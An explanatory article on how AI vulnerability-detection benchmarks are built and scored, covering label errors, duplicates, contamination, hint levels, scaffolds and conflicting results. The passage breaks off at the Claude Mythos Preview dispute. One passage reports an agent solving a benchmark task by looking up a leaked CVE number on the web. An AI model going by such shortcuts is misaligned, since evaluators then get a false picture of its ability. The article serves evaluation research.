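# How benchmarks for AI vulnerability detection are built and graded, and why scores change with prompts, scaffolds and follow-up instructions

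## What a vulnerability-detection benchmark measures

A vulnerability-detection benchmark tests how well an AI model finds security flaws in software. Its builders collect programs, or pieces of programs, with known, documented flaws. They give this code to a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, compare its answers with the documented flaws, and publish the result, usually as a percentage. AI companies cite these percentages as evidence of what their models can do, and the figures have risen fast. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The meaning of such a percentage depends on many choices that the percentage itself does not show.

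### A flaw and its repair

The following function, in the programming language C, looks up one entry in a list of test scores.

```c
int read_score(int *scores, int count, int i) {
    return scores[i];
}
```

Here `scores` is the list, `count` is the number of entries in it, and `i` is the position somebody wants. Nothing in the function compares `i` with `count`. If the list has ten entries and the request is for position 500, C does not object. The program may crash, or it may read whatever happens to lie in memory at that distance from the list and return it as though it were a score. A programmer who noticed this would add one line:

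```c
int read_score(int *scores, int count, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= count) return -1;
    return scores[i];
}
```

A request for a position outside the list now gets −1, and the memory beyond the list stays unread.

Whether the first version contains a vulnerability depends on the rest of the program. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and they advise against using the word where there is no security impact. The missing line is a vulnerability if a website passes a visitor's number straight to `read_score`, because a stranger might then read memory that holds another person's data. If all the code that calls `read_score` checks the number first, the omission is untidy but not a vulnerability. Someone who sees only the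 function can't tell for certain which case applies.

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities that the CVE Program runs. The catalogue's rules call for separate entries when programmers could fix two flaws independently, and for a single entry when one flaw occurs only because of another. The number of vulnerabilities counted in a program therefore depends partly on these rules, and so does the count in a benchmark built from the catalogue. A CWE is a category in the standard list of weakness types. The missing check in `read_score` falls under CWE-125, "out-of-bounds read", as do thousands of similar mistakes in unrelated programs.

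Programmers record changes to their code as commits. The fix commit is the one that repaired the vulnerability; for `read_score`, it adds one line. Benchmark builders value fix commits because each one provides a vulnerable and a repaired version of the same code. Real fix commits can be nearly as short. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a C function that requests a block of memory and uses the result even if the request fails. The repair added two lines.

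### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the evaluators show a model 100 functions, 50 of them vulnerable and 50 repaired, and ask for a yes or no on each. When the model flags a vulnerable function, that is a true positive (TP), and when it flags a repaired one, a false positive (FP). A vulnerable function that it clears is a false negative (FN), and a repaired one that it clears is a true negative. Three standard measures follow from the counts:

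Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Precision is the share of the model's reports that are real vulnerabilities. Recall is the share of the benchmark's known vulnerabilities that the model reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that is closer to the lower value. If a benchmark contains 50 vulnerable functions and the model flags 60 functions, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 40/60, or 67%, its recall is 40/50, or 80%, and its F1 is 73%.

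These scores make the model look better than it is. A program that answered "vulnerable" every time would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%, only six points behind the model. Some benchmarks therefore report a pair score, the share of before-and-after pairs in which the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. The program that always answers "vulnerable" would get a pair score of zero because it never clears the fixed version.

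A benchmark's list of known vulnerabilities may also be incomplete. The C function that Sun and colleagues describe contains another flaw of the same type, which the fix commit did not touch. If a model reports only this other flaw, a lenient grader will count a hit, and a strict one will count a miss and a false alarm. Both grades are inaccurate, because the model found a real flaw but missed the listed one. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-Test* that nobody can enumerate all the vulnerabilities in a codebase (the full source code of a program), so recall against a fixed list is a biased measure. That seems right if recall is read as the fraction of all flaws found. The objection is weaker when comparing two models on the same list, since neither gets credit for unlisted flaws, though one may lose more credit than the other.

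### Four tasks under one name

People say "finding vulnerabilities" of at least four different tasks, and `read_score` can serve as the example for each.

The simplest task is judging a snippet. The model gets the few lines of `read_score` and says whether they are vulnerable. It doesn't have to find the function in the larger program, and if half the snippets in the set are vulnerable, random guessing is right half the time. Many benchmarks take this form because the samples are easy to get. Sun and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that several benchmarks treat each function changed by a fix commit as a separate sample.

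A model has more to do when it must list the flaws in given code. For example, it might get the file that holds `read_score` and thirty other functions, and have to report every suspected flaw without being told how many there are, or whether there are any. Graders then have to decide whether the written report describes the flaw on record, which is much harder than checking a yes-or-no answer.

In a reproduction task, the model receives a description of a flaw, for instance that the program returns stray memory when a visitor asks for a score that does not exist, and must construct an input that triggers it. An automatic test, called an oracle, runs the program on that input and checks whether the answer counts. CyberGym, the source of the 85% figure, tests this task, although Anthropic calls it a vulnerability-finding benchmark. Shi and colleagues point out that it credits only the one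 disclosed vulnerability in each task, so a model that finds a different genuine flaw scores nothing.

Searching a codebase without a target is closest to what a human security researcher does. The model gets the whole program with no description of a flaw and must decide where to look. Evaluators can't compute recall over all the flaws because there is no complete answer key, but they can count the flaws that people confirm and calculate what share of the reports survive review. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a security company's tally of the flaws that Anthropic has reported, gives Anthropic's claimed "true positive rate" as 94.2%. Statisticians use that phrase for recall, but this figure can only be a form of precision, because the total number of vulnerabilities in the scanned projects is unknown.

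A score on one of these tasks does not carry over to another. Precision can fall between snippets and a whole codebase even if the model judges each function equally well. The hypothetical model above flagged 80% of the vulnerable functions and 40% of the repaired ones, for a precision of 67%. If it kept those rates in a codebase of 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, it would flag 80 vulnerable functions and 3,960 sound ones, for a precision of 2%. Unlike open search, reproduction gives the model a description of the flaw, so it does not have to choose where to look, which may be most of the work in a large program. But a model might recognise a flaw at once and still fail to build the input that triggers it.

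In SWE-Test, a model's score on fixed targets was a poor guide to how many bugs it found in an open search. For the fixed targets, Shi and colleagues gave models a particular branch in a real C or C++ program and asked for an input that would make the program take it. For the open search, they had five models explore 11 programs for 12 hours each with no target. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 tied on the fixed targets, each reaching 35.0% when it could query its distance from the target and 8.3% when it could not. In the open search, Kimi-K2.6 found four confirmed bugs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found two. Qwen3.7-Max reached 30.0% of the fixed targets with feedback but found no confirmed bugs in the open search. The two rankings are somewhat related, since a version of Qwen3.8-Max came first in both, and with bug counts this low, luck may explain much of the remaining difference.

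### Exploiting and patching

Detecting a flaw requires only knowing that it exists and where it is. Exploiting it means using it to gain something the program should have refused. For `read_score`, that would require, among other things, that the memory past the end of the list contain something valuable. Patching means removing the flaw while keeping the program working, so a version of `read_score` that always returned −1 would be secure but would not count as a patch.

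OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a pipeline with separate stages for discovery, validation, assessment of exploitability and patch generation. OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and developed working exploits for 948 of them (55%), according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The other 776 may not all be failures, since some real flaws may be impossible to exploit. But a benchmark that counted only exploits would have recorded little more than half of the vulnerabilities the model reproduced. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a vulnerability that the evaluators specify in advance, so GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5%, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders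 and Rates It Critical* (2026), does not directly measure detection.

### What current models find in real software

Current models find serious flaws in software that specialists have tested for years. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had discovered 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated high severity. On November 5, OpenAI introduced its newest security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* and said it had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, all rated high severity by Mozilla, as EconoTimes reports. People have not confirmed and fixed flaws as quickly as models report them. By October, Anthropic had collected over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning important software, and its staff had reviewed about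 6,000. In November, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked "fixed", and noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The low number of fixes probably reflects volunteers' limited time more than the quality of the reports, most of which are not yet public. The curl figure raises more concern about precision, although it covers a single project.

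### The thing that gets the score

Strictly, the model is only the trained system, although so far the term has stood for whatever produced the answers, as it does in most headlines. The prompt is the text of the instructions given to the model. For larger tasks, evaluators also need a scaffold (many authors say harness), which is software that gives the model tools such as a file viewer, manages how much of the code it sees at once, and runs it in a loop until it finishes. They also choose an effort setting, which governs how long the model reasons, and a token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write in one attempt. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to draw out a model's ability, including the number of attempts and any follow-up instruction, such as a request to check the first answer.

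A benchmark scores a configuration, of which the model is one part. Shi and colleagues use "configuration" for a model paired with a scaffold. The term should also cover the prompt, the effort setting and the budget, since the evaluator has to fix all of them before there is anything to grade.

The model can account for a large part of a benchmark score. Bot Mutiny reports that, with the same research scaffold, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux vulnerabilities and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166. But the rest of the configuration can matter as much. On the fixed targets of SWE-Test, with feedback and one attempt per task, which of two models scored higher depended on the scaffold. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 41.7% to 35.0% in Claude Code, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro won by 20.7% to 10.0% in Terminus 2.

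## Collecting vulnerable code and labelling it

Builders of vulnerability datasets mostly infer their labels from records that programmers made for other purposes. They take entries from the CVE catalogue, find the commit that fixed each one, and extract the functions that the commit changed. They label the old version of each function vulnerable and the new version safe, then remove duplicates and split the collection into training and test sets. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual method and gives BigVul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul, all large public collections, as examples. The datasets can be very large because nobody has to read the code, but every step introduces errors.

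### Finding the fix commit

Many CVE entries link to the fix, but some of the links lead to the wrong place. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found that BigVul had incorrectly traced most of its reports about Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, because Chromium's code history is not on GitHub. Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable entries.

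Builders can also search commit messages for security-related words, which catches fixes that never received a CVE entry. The builders of Devign, a 2019 dataset, did this and then had people check the commits. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) still traced 54% of the wrong labels in Devign to commits the builders had mistaken for security fixes. The share was 21% in BigVul and 3% in DiverseVul, whose builders could use other security records.

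Extracting functions from their files does less harm. Croft and colleagues found that about 18% of BigVul's functions were incomplete, but nearly all of these were missing only something at the start, and detectors trained on complete functions did not perform significantly better. Occasionally, though, the missing part contains the flaw. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a BigVul entry that includes 23 lines of a 129-line function and omits the faulty memory access.

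### Labelling everything the commit touched

Suppose the original `read_score` had not received `count`. To add the missing check, the programmer would have to make `count` an input and change every function that calls `read_score` to supply it. Those changes would be part of the fix commit, so the pipeline would label all the callers vulnerable. Risse and colleagues attribute between 38% and 66% of the wrong labels in three datasets to such knock-on changes, and another 8% to 31% to unrelated edits such as new comments or spacing.

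For example, one commit in zstd, a data-compression library, changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. Zhang and Chen ran the code from before and after the commit and found that only one function had the defect, a missing check on the space left in a block of memory. In the other three, the commit had added debugging messages. The CVE entry also assigns the flaw the wrong CWE, one for timing problems between parallel operations. A benchmark that graded answers by CWE would mark a correct description of this flaw as wrong.

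Hand-labelling avoids most of these errors but doesn't scale. Ding and colleagues checked a sample of the hand-labelled dataset SVEN and found that 94% of the labels were correct, but SVEN contains only about 1,600 functions and covers nine CWEs. Having a language model read the commits takes less work. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how CleanVul's builders had a model rate each change from 0 to 4 for how likely it was to fix a vulnerability, so that they could discard test updates and general tidying.

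### Removing duplicates and splitting by date

Many published detectors are fairly small models trained on one part of a dataset and tested on the rest. If the same function is in both parts, the detector can repeat a memorised answer. To find copies, builders usually compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each function and discard any function whose hash has already appeared. DiverseVul's builders did this, but a copy with different spacing has a different hash. Ding and colleagues found that 3.3% of DiverseVul's vulnerable test functions were still copies of training functions. The figure was 12.7% for BigVul and 18.9% for CVEfixes, where nobody had removed duplicates.

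A vulnerable function and its repaired version may differ by one line, so benchmark builders can't delete every near-copy. Croft and colleagues therefore counted near-copies as duplicates only if they had the same label.

Most datasets randomly split functions between training and test sets. A detector may then train on the repaired version of a function and be tested on the older, vulnerable version. One commit may also fix the same mistake in several functions, and a random split scatters these across both sets. Splitting by commit date and keeping each commit whole prevents both problems. The passage of time itself seems to matter less. When Croft and colleagues trained a detector on the oldest code in three datasets, its performance did not decline significantly as the test code got newer.

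### How many labels are wrong

The most quoted figures on this subject, that 20–71% of vulnerability labels are inaccurate and 17–99% of samples are duplicates, come from the abstract of Croft and colleagues' 2023 study. To check the labels, the team drew 70 functions marked vulnerable from each of four datasets, and two members independently compared the changed lines with the reported flaw. Labels were wrong for 20% of the sample from Devign, 46% from BigVul and 71% from D2A, and for none from Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs. The study's detailed results for duplicates differ slightly from its abstract, at 10% in Devign, 17% in BigVul, 84% in Juliet and 98% in D2A. The effect of duplicates varied by dataset. After the researchers removed copies shared between training and test data, one detector's recall fell from 63% to 5% on D2A but hardly changed on BigVul.

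These ranges are now mostly of historical interest. They describe datasets published by 2021, and the upper end of each comes from D2A. D2A takes its labels from the warnings of a static analyser, a program that checks code without running it. But people still cite the ranges as if they described the whole field. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, give both ranges among their reasons for not relying on existing benchmarks.

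Later audits of the same datasets produced very different numbers. The table gives the share of vulnerable labels that each audit upheld.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 24% | 47% | – |
| BigVul | 54% | 25% | 39% | 40% |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | 65% | 56% |

Ding and colleagues took their figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from the DiverseVul paper. The human audits covered only 50 to 100 functions per dataset, so differences of ten points may be due to chance, but the gap for Devign is too large to explain that way. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the function merely called vulnerable code, and they also accepted doubtful cases, whereas Risse and colleagues accepted only the function where the flaw originated. Risse and colleagues also suggest that the earlier audit included functions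 labelled safe, whose labels are more often right, but Croft and colleagues say they examined only vulnerable labels. The different definitions of a vulnerable function therefore probably explain most of the gap.

Zhang and Chen's audit is the only one that covers every vulnerable label in its datasets. They had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0 with a set of testing tools, rebuild the old and repaired versions of each program and try to make the labelled function fail. The agent tested 35,849 functions, taking about 20 minutes on each, at a total cost of $60,000. It confirmed 57% of the labels, overturned 19% and left the rest undecided, but it overturned 43% of the labels in BigVul. The 40% in the table is a minimum because some undecided functions may well be vulnerable.

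Wrong labels can make a detector look much better than it is. Zhang and Chen took five detectors trained on the original labels and regraded their answers against the corrected ones. F1 fell for all five on both BigVul and DiverseVul. For LineVul, a detector that reads the text of a function, precision on BigVul fell from 91% to 47%, while recall stayed at about 81%. LineVul had probably learned in part to recognise the kind of functions that fix commits touch, and the original labels counted those answers as correct. Risse and colleagues showed that a detector can score well on BigVul with very little information about the code. Their simple classifier used only the number of times each word occurs in a function, and it reached an F1 of 86%, against 96% for the best published detector. On DiverseVul, the same method reached only 11%.

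Yadav (2025), in *R+R*, also found many labelling errors in data that several published studies had used. Across samples chosen with a focus on the ten most dangerous CWEs, 56% of the labels were wrong, and only 31% of the samples had both a correct label and complete code.

### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix these faults. They merged BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, and left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. They removed all spaces and line breaks before hashing the code, so that copies differing only in layout would be matched as duplicates.

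A function counts as vulnerable in PrimeVul only if it meets one of two rules. Under OneFunc, it must be the only function that a security-related commit changed. NVDCheck uses the flaw's description in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government database that adds detail to CVE entries. The description must name the function or its file, and if it names only the file, the function must be the only one changed there. The one-line repair of `read_score` passes OneFunc. If the repair also changed the callers, the function would have to meet NVDCheck instead. Commits with no qualifying function are left out, so the dataset leans towards flaws with compact repairs.

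The resulting dataset contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects. The oldest 80% form the training set and the newest 10% form the test set. Ding and colleagues also paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions when the two shared at least 80% of their text. The pair score draws on these 5,480 pairs.

Models scored far lower on PrimeVul than on BigVul. The seven-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68% on BigVul after training on it, but the same trained model scored 3% on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul instead raised this only to 18%. Cleaner labels and the removal of copies presumably account for much of the drop, but vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, at about 3% compared with about 6% in BigVul, which by itself lowers precision.

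Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 functions and found 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels correct. Zhang and Chen's agent later confirmed 92.2% of the 6,004 vulnerable labels in their copy of PrimeVul and overturned 1.5%, with nearly all the rest undecided. "Confirmed" means only that the agent found a real defect in the labelled function. It may not be the defect in the CVE entry, the fix may not remove it, and an attacker may not be able to reach it. When two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the PrimeVul confirmations without knowing the agent's verdicts, they supported 91. If that rate holds for all the confirmations, about 84% of the vulnerable labels have solid support, close to the original estimate.

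PrimeVul is still a standard test. *AEGIS* (2026) calls it the most rigorous benchmark for judging single functions, and *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses its pairs to compare detection systems. The test set has changed, though. Ding and colleagues list 564 test pairs, while *AEGIS* and Walker's *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (2026) each report 435. Pair scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore cover different pairs.

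### Planted flaws

Builders who write the flaws themselves don't have to infer the labels. Juliet consists of small programs generated from known patterns of mistakes, each with a flawed version and a sound one, which is why Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels in it. But about a quarter of Juliet's functions have an exact copy with the opposite label. Many are helper functions that, like the first version of `read_score`, contain no checks. They appear in both the flawed and the sound programs because only the values passed to them determine whether the program is flawed.

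The greater problem is that the tests are easy. Korda and Evron point out that Juliet's file names include the type of weakness, so a model that sees them can identify it without reading the code. Sun and colleagues report that current systems often score so close to the maximum on hand-made benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish between them.

Flaws planted in large, real programs are much harder to find. In 2025, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Zhang and Chen note that the systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Planting flaws in real programs keeps the answer key clear and makes the search realistic, but the planted flaws are limited to those the organisers thought of.

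### Why "safe" is the weaker label

A vulnerable label rests on some evidence that a person found and repaired a flaw, but a safe label usually means only that nobody has reported one. BigVul labels as safe every function that a fix commit left unchanged in the files it edited. Croft and colleagues found functions there that were labelled safe at one date and vulnerable at a later one, although their code had not changed, so the flaw had been present all along. Such contradictions are rare within BigVul, but they reveal only the flaws that somebody later discovered. They are more common when researchers combine datasets. Zhang and Chen found that about one in ten of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul or DiverseVul also has a safe label somewhere in the three datasets.

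A repaired function can still contain other flaws. In the C function from Sun and colleagues, for example, the fix left a second flaw of the same type. When Walker asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list the flaws in PrimeVul's repaired functions, it reported at least one in 37% to 52% of them, depending on the instructions. A grader who trusted the safe labels would count all of these reports as false alarms. Walker thinks many of them are, because the model reported a flaw only in the repaired version in 16% to 27% of pairs, and repairs can't have introduced new flaws that often. That is plausible, but the model may also have missed flaws in the original versions that it then reported in the repaired ones.

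A function labelled safe may be safe only in its own program, but most datasets give the function alone. Risse and colleagues took 90 functions labelled safe, tried to imagine a program in which each would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

Testing does not settle whether code is safe, since a failed attempt to trigger a flaw may just be a poor attempt. Zhang and Chen overturned a "vulnerable" label only after seven checks, including that the test had run the disputed line and that their tools could have detected the suspected defect. They also required an explanation based on the source code. It is more practical to have people select code that looks dangerous and establish that it is safe. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of 26 Python projects, includes 120 such traps, labelled by hand.

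Doubtful safe labels probably hurt the strongest models most, because they are the likeliest to find flaws that nobody has listed.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark material in a model's training data. It causes the same problem as duplicates, but the benchmark's builders can't inspect the training data to find the copies. An open-source program, its CVE entry, its fix commit and any articles about the flaw are all public, and language models train on public text and code. A model may therefore have memorized that a function was vulnerable without being able to detect the flaw from the code. Splitting PrimeVul by date does not help, because the dataset dates from 2024 and newer models may have been trained on all of it.

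*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by comparing public code with code that no model should have seen. The public set consisted of 100 open-source Java projects, each with a vulnerability from the CVE catalogue. The private set consisted of 35 vulnerabilities that developers had recorded and fixed in their own commercial product, Teamscale, which has 1.7 million lines of code. For each vulnerability, the researchers gave the model the files that the fix had changed and asked which methods (Java's term for functions) needed repair. A report counted as a hit if it named at least one method that the fix had changed, and as a false alarm otherwise.

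| Model | F1, open-source code | F1, closed code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 28% | 29 |
| o3-mini | 65% | 40% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 32% | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% | 35% | 15 |

Average precision fell from 56% on public code to 34% on private code, a statistically significant drop for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Contamination would explain this, but so would a harder program. All the private flaws come from one company's product, Teamscale, which Dozono and colleagues acknowledge may be unusual. More than half of the public flaws, but only 10 of the 35 private ones, involve injection, where an attacker hides commands in a program's input. GPT-4o did slightly better on the private injection flaws than on the public ones. The models are also old by now, so the gap of about 20 points supports checking for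 contamination more than it shows how large the effect is today.

### Three remedies

**Newer flaws.** Evaluators can restrict the test to vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *JavaVulBench* (2026) divides its test set separately for each model into "risky" flaws from before the cutoff and "clean" ones from after it. Models with different cutoffs therefore have different clean sets, and each new model leaves fewer clean flaws to test on. A new CVE entry may also describe old code, so a model could have trained on the vulnerable function before the flaw was reported, although it could not have learned the answer from the report.

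There is little evidence on how much this remedy changes scores. Dozono and colleagues split their public set into 81 vulnerabilities recorded before 2023 and 19 recorded later. F1 was lower on the later group for all five models, but the difference was significant only for o3-mini. This was a weak test, because 18 of the 19 later records date from 2023 and the earliest training cutoff among the models was October 2023, so many of the later flaws were probably public in time for training. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) splits 834 Linux kernel samples more strictly, into those from before 2025 and those from after the models' cutoffs, and reports no measurable advantage from contamination. But the models in that study made strongly one-sided errors on old and new code alike. A model that gives nearly every sample the same verdict makes little use of memorized answers, so the result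 may not carry over to stronger models or to tasks with more detailed answers.

**Private code.** Code that has never been public is the surest protection against contamination, provided that the companies running the models don't train on what evaluators send them. But outsiders can't inspect the labels or repeat the test, which is a serious loss given how many errors audits have found in public datasets. A private set also tends to come from one organisation, as in the Teamscale comparison. If models then score higher on a public benchmark, nobody can tell whether that benchmark is contaminated or just easier.

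Evaluators can alter public code so that it no longer matches what a model may have memorised. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark for the programming language Rust, describes a test of this in which three models were deliberately trained on the benchmark, then tested on the original code and three rewritten versions. The training raised the models' scores on the original code. One form of rewriting removed up to 71.2 points of that inflation in the score for naming the faulty lines. However, the contaminated Qwen models still did well at saying whether code was vulnerable. Rewriting therefore seems to protect tests that ask where a vulnerability is better than tests that ask only whether there is one.

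## Deciding how much code and how many hints the model gets

Once the code is labelled, the benchmark's builders decide how much of it to show the model and what to tell the model about it. Because these choices vary, two reports that a model "found" the same bug can describe very different achievements.

### A function, a file or a repository

Testing a model on single functions takes little compute. The functions fit into any model's input and match the way datasets such as PrimeVul store their labels. But many flaws, like the one in `read_score`, depend on code elsewhere, and some can't be seen in any single function. If one function checks a number and another changes it afterwards, each may look sound when read alone. Builders can add the missing code to the sample, and Sun and colleagues annotate the flaws in ChainVul with the context they depend on.

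A whole file usually contains several related functions, but their callers may be in other files, and the model has to find the flaw among a lot of sound code. A repository contains all the relevant code but is often too long for a model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Evaluators must then give the model tools to open and search files, or split the code into pieces and run the model on each one.

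One of the best-known recent bugs in the FreeBSD operating system is in a 58-line function, in a file of 1,653 lines, in a kernel of about 7.5 million lines. Evaluators who show a model only that function have already done nearly all of the searching themselves.

A narrow selection can still be fair, because a real scanning system may also cut a program into functions and show the model one at a time. But the operators of such a system don't know which function is vulnerable, so they have to pay to run the model on all of them and deal with all the false alarms. Evaluators who already know the answer can choose the right function and avoid the other runs and their false alarms.

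### From an open search to a named flaw

Hints can be varied while the code stays the same. *BountyBench* (2025), by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, does this with 40 vulnerabilities from 25 open-source projects, for which companies or foundations had paid rewards, known as bug bounties. The projects range from about 2,500 to nearly 800,000 lines. The models work as agents, running commands and reading the results. There are four levels of information:

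1. The agent gets the codebase and no hint.
2. It also gets the CWE of the flaw.
3. It gets the CWE and the title of the original bounty report.
4. It gets the entire report.

At the first three levels, the agent must find a vulnerability and write a script that demonstrates it. The table compares the first level with the last for eight agents, each with up to three attempts per task.

| Agent | No hint | Full report |
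|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| Custom scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Custom scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom scaffold with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Custom scaffold with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Custom scaffold with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% |

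Hints change the agents' ranking as well as their scores. Codex CLI with o3 ranked first at open search but fourth with the full report, while GPT-4.1 found nothing without a hint and came third with one. However, scores in the first column range only from zero to five successes out of 40 tasks, so the order there is mostly luck.

The jump between the columns also exaggerates the effect of information, because the task changes at the last level. An agent with the full report has to exploit one documented flaw instead of detecting one, and it gets the script that will check its work. The first three levels show the effect of information better. *BountyBench* gives confidence intervals for each agent's success rate. The interval excluded zero for one agent without a hint, for two with the CWE, and for all eight with the CWE and title.

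Giving the eight agents the CWE raised the total value of the bounties they earned from $9,700 to $18,705. That total depends on a few large rewards, and two of the agents earned less with the hint. *BountyBench* suggests that the CWE is a modest hint because fewer than 1,000 CWEs exist, so a searcher could try them in turn. But the runs with the correct CWE cost $1,048, so trying even 25 candidate CWEs would have cost about $26,000 at the same prices, more than the bounties were worth. The wrong guesses would also have produced false reports.

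A title given as a hint can reveal more than its writers intended. The title for one flaw in curl included the CVE number. Claude Code looked up the number on the web, read the curl project's description of the flaw and then solved the task. Evaluators who supply hints therefore need to consider what the agent can look up with them.

The right amount of information depends partly on how strong the models are, because a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or all score near the maximum. In 2025 the agents' scores differed most at the levels with more information. The researchers expected the levels with less information to become more useful as agents improved.

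### Several flaws in one file

Most benchmarks list one flaw per sample, but a real file may have several, and a model may stop after finding one. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, tested this with files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments). They had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrite real files from GitHub to contain one, three, five or nine flaws, with 1,000 files for each combination of flaw count and programming language. They then asked five models to list every CWE present in each file, choosing from a standard list of the 25 most dangerous. The table gives the recall of Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest model overall.

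| Flaws per file | C | C++ | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 82% | 93% | 51% |
| 3 | 62% | 44% | 61% | 40% |
| 5 | 54% | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| 9 | 46% | 45% | 43% | 59% |

In C, recall halves as the number of flaws per file rises. It would stay the same if the model searched equally well for every flaw. Precision was close to 100% in nearly every test, so the models gave short, correct lists that left out the remaining flaws. Pushkar and colleagues call this count bias. In Python, recall fell at three flaws per file and then recovered for four of the five models, ending above its starting point for two and a few points below it for the other two. The fifth model, Mistral-3.2-24B, shows no recovery, but its Python results are identical to its C results, presumably because of a copying error.

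*MultiVulnBench*, a larger project by much the same team (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues), reports the same pattern in 20,000 files, some of which contain no planted flaw. It emphasises a stricter score, the share of files for which the model's list of flaws is exactly right. For Mistral-3.2-24B on JavaScript, this score fell from 95.8% with one flaw per file to 5.2% with nine. Some of the fall is expected, because a model that found each flaw independently 95.8% of the time would find all nine in only about 68% of files. The further drop from 68% to 5% needs another explanation.

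Count bias may explain the drop in recall, but so may the way the researchers made the files. The answer key lists the flaws that Qwen2.5-32B was asked to plant. Planting nine flaws in one file without breaking it is harder than planting one, and if Qwen sometimes failed, the key lists flaws that aren't in the files, which would lower recall even for a perfect detector. The near-perfect precision is also suspicious, because models often raise false alarms about real code. The planted flaws may have been conspicuous, and Pushkar and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have left traces such as sudden changes of style. Gupta and colleagues add that at some flaw counts the files contained CWEs that were too similar, which inflated the scores.

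The tested models, which include GPT-4o-mini, are also well behind current ones, and each answered in a single pass. The size of the drop in recall may differ for an agent that can go through a file several times. Even so, recall on files with one flaw is a poor estimate of recall on badly written files with many flaws, where a security review matters most.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

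In April 2026, several security companies tested older or cheaper models on the same few bugs and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they had shown the models different amounts of code. The bugs came from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities a large advance and potentially dangerous. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented some of the bugs the model had found as evidence of this ability. The companies mainly tested two of them, a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a related operating system known for its security.

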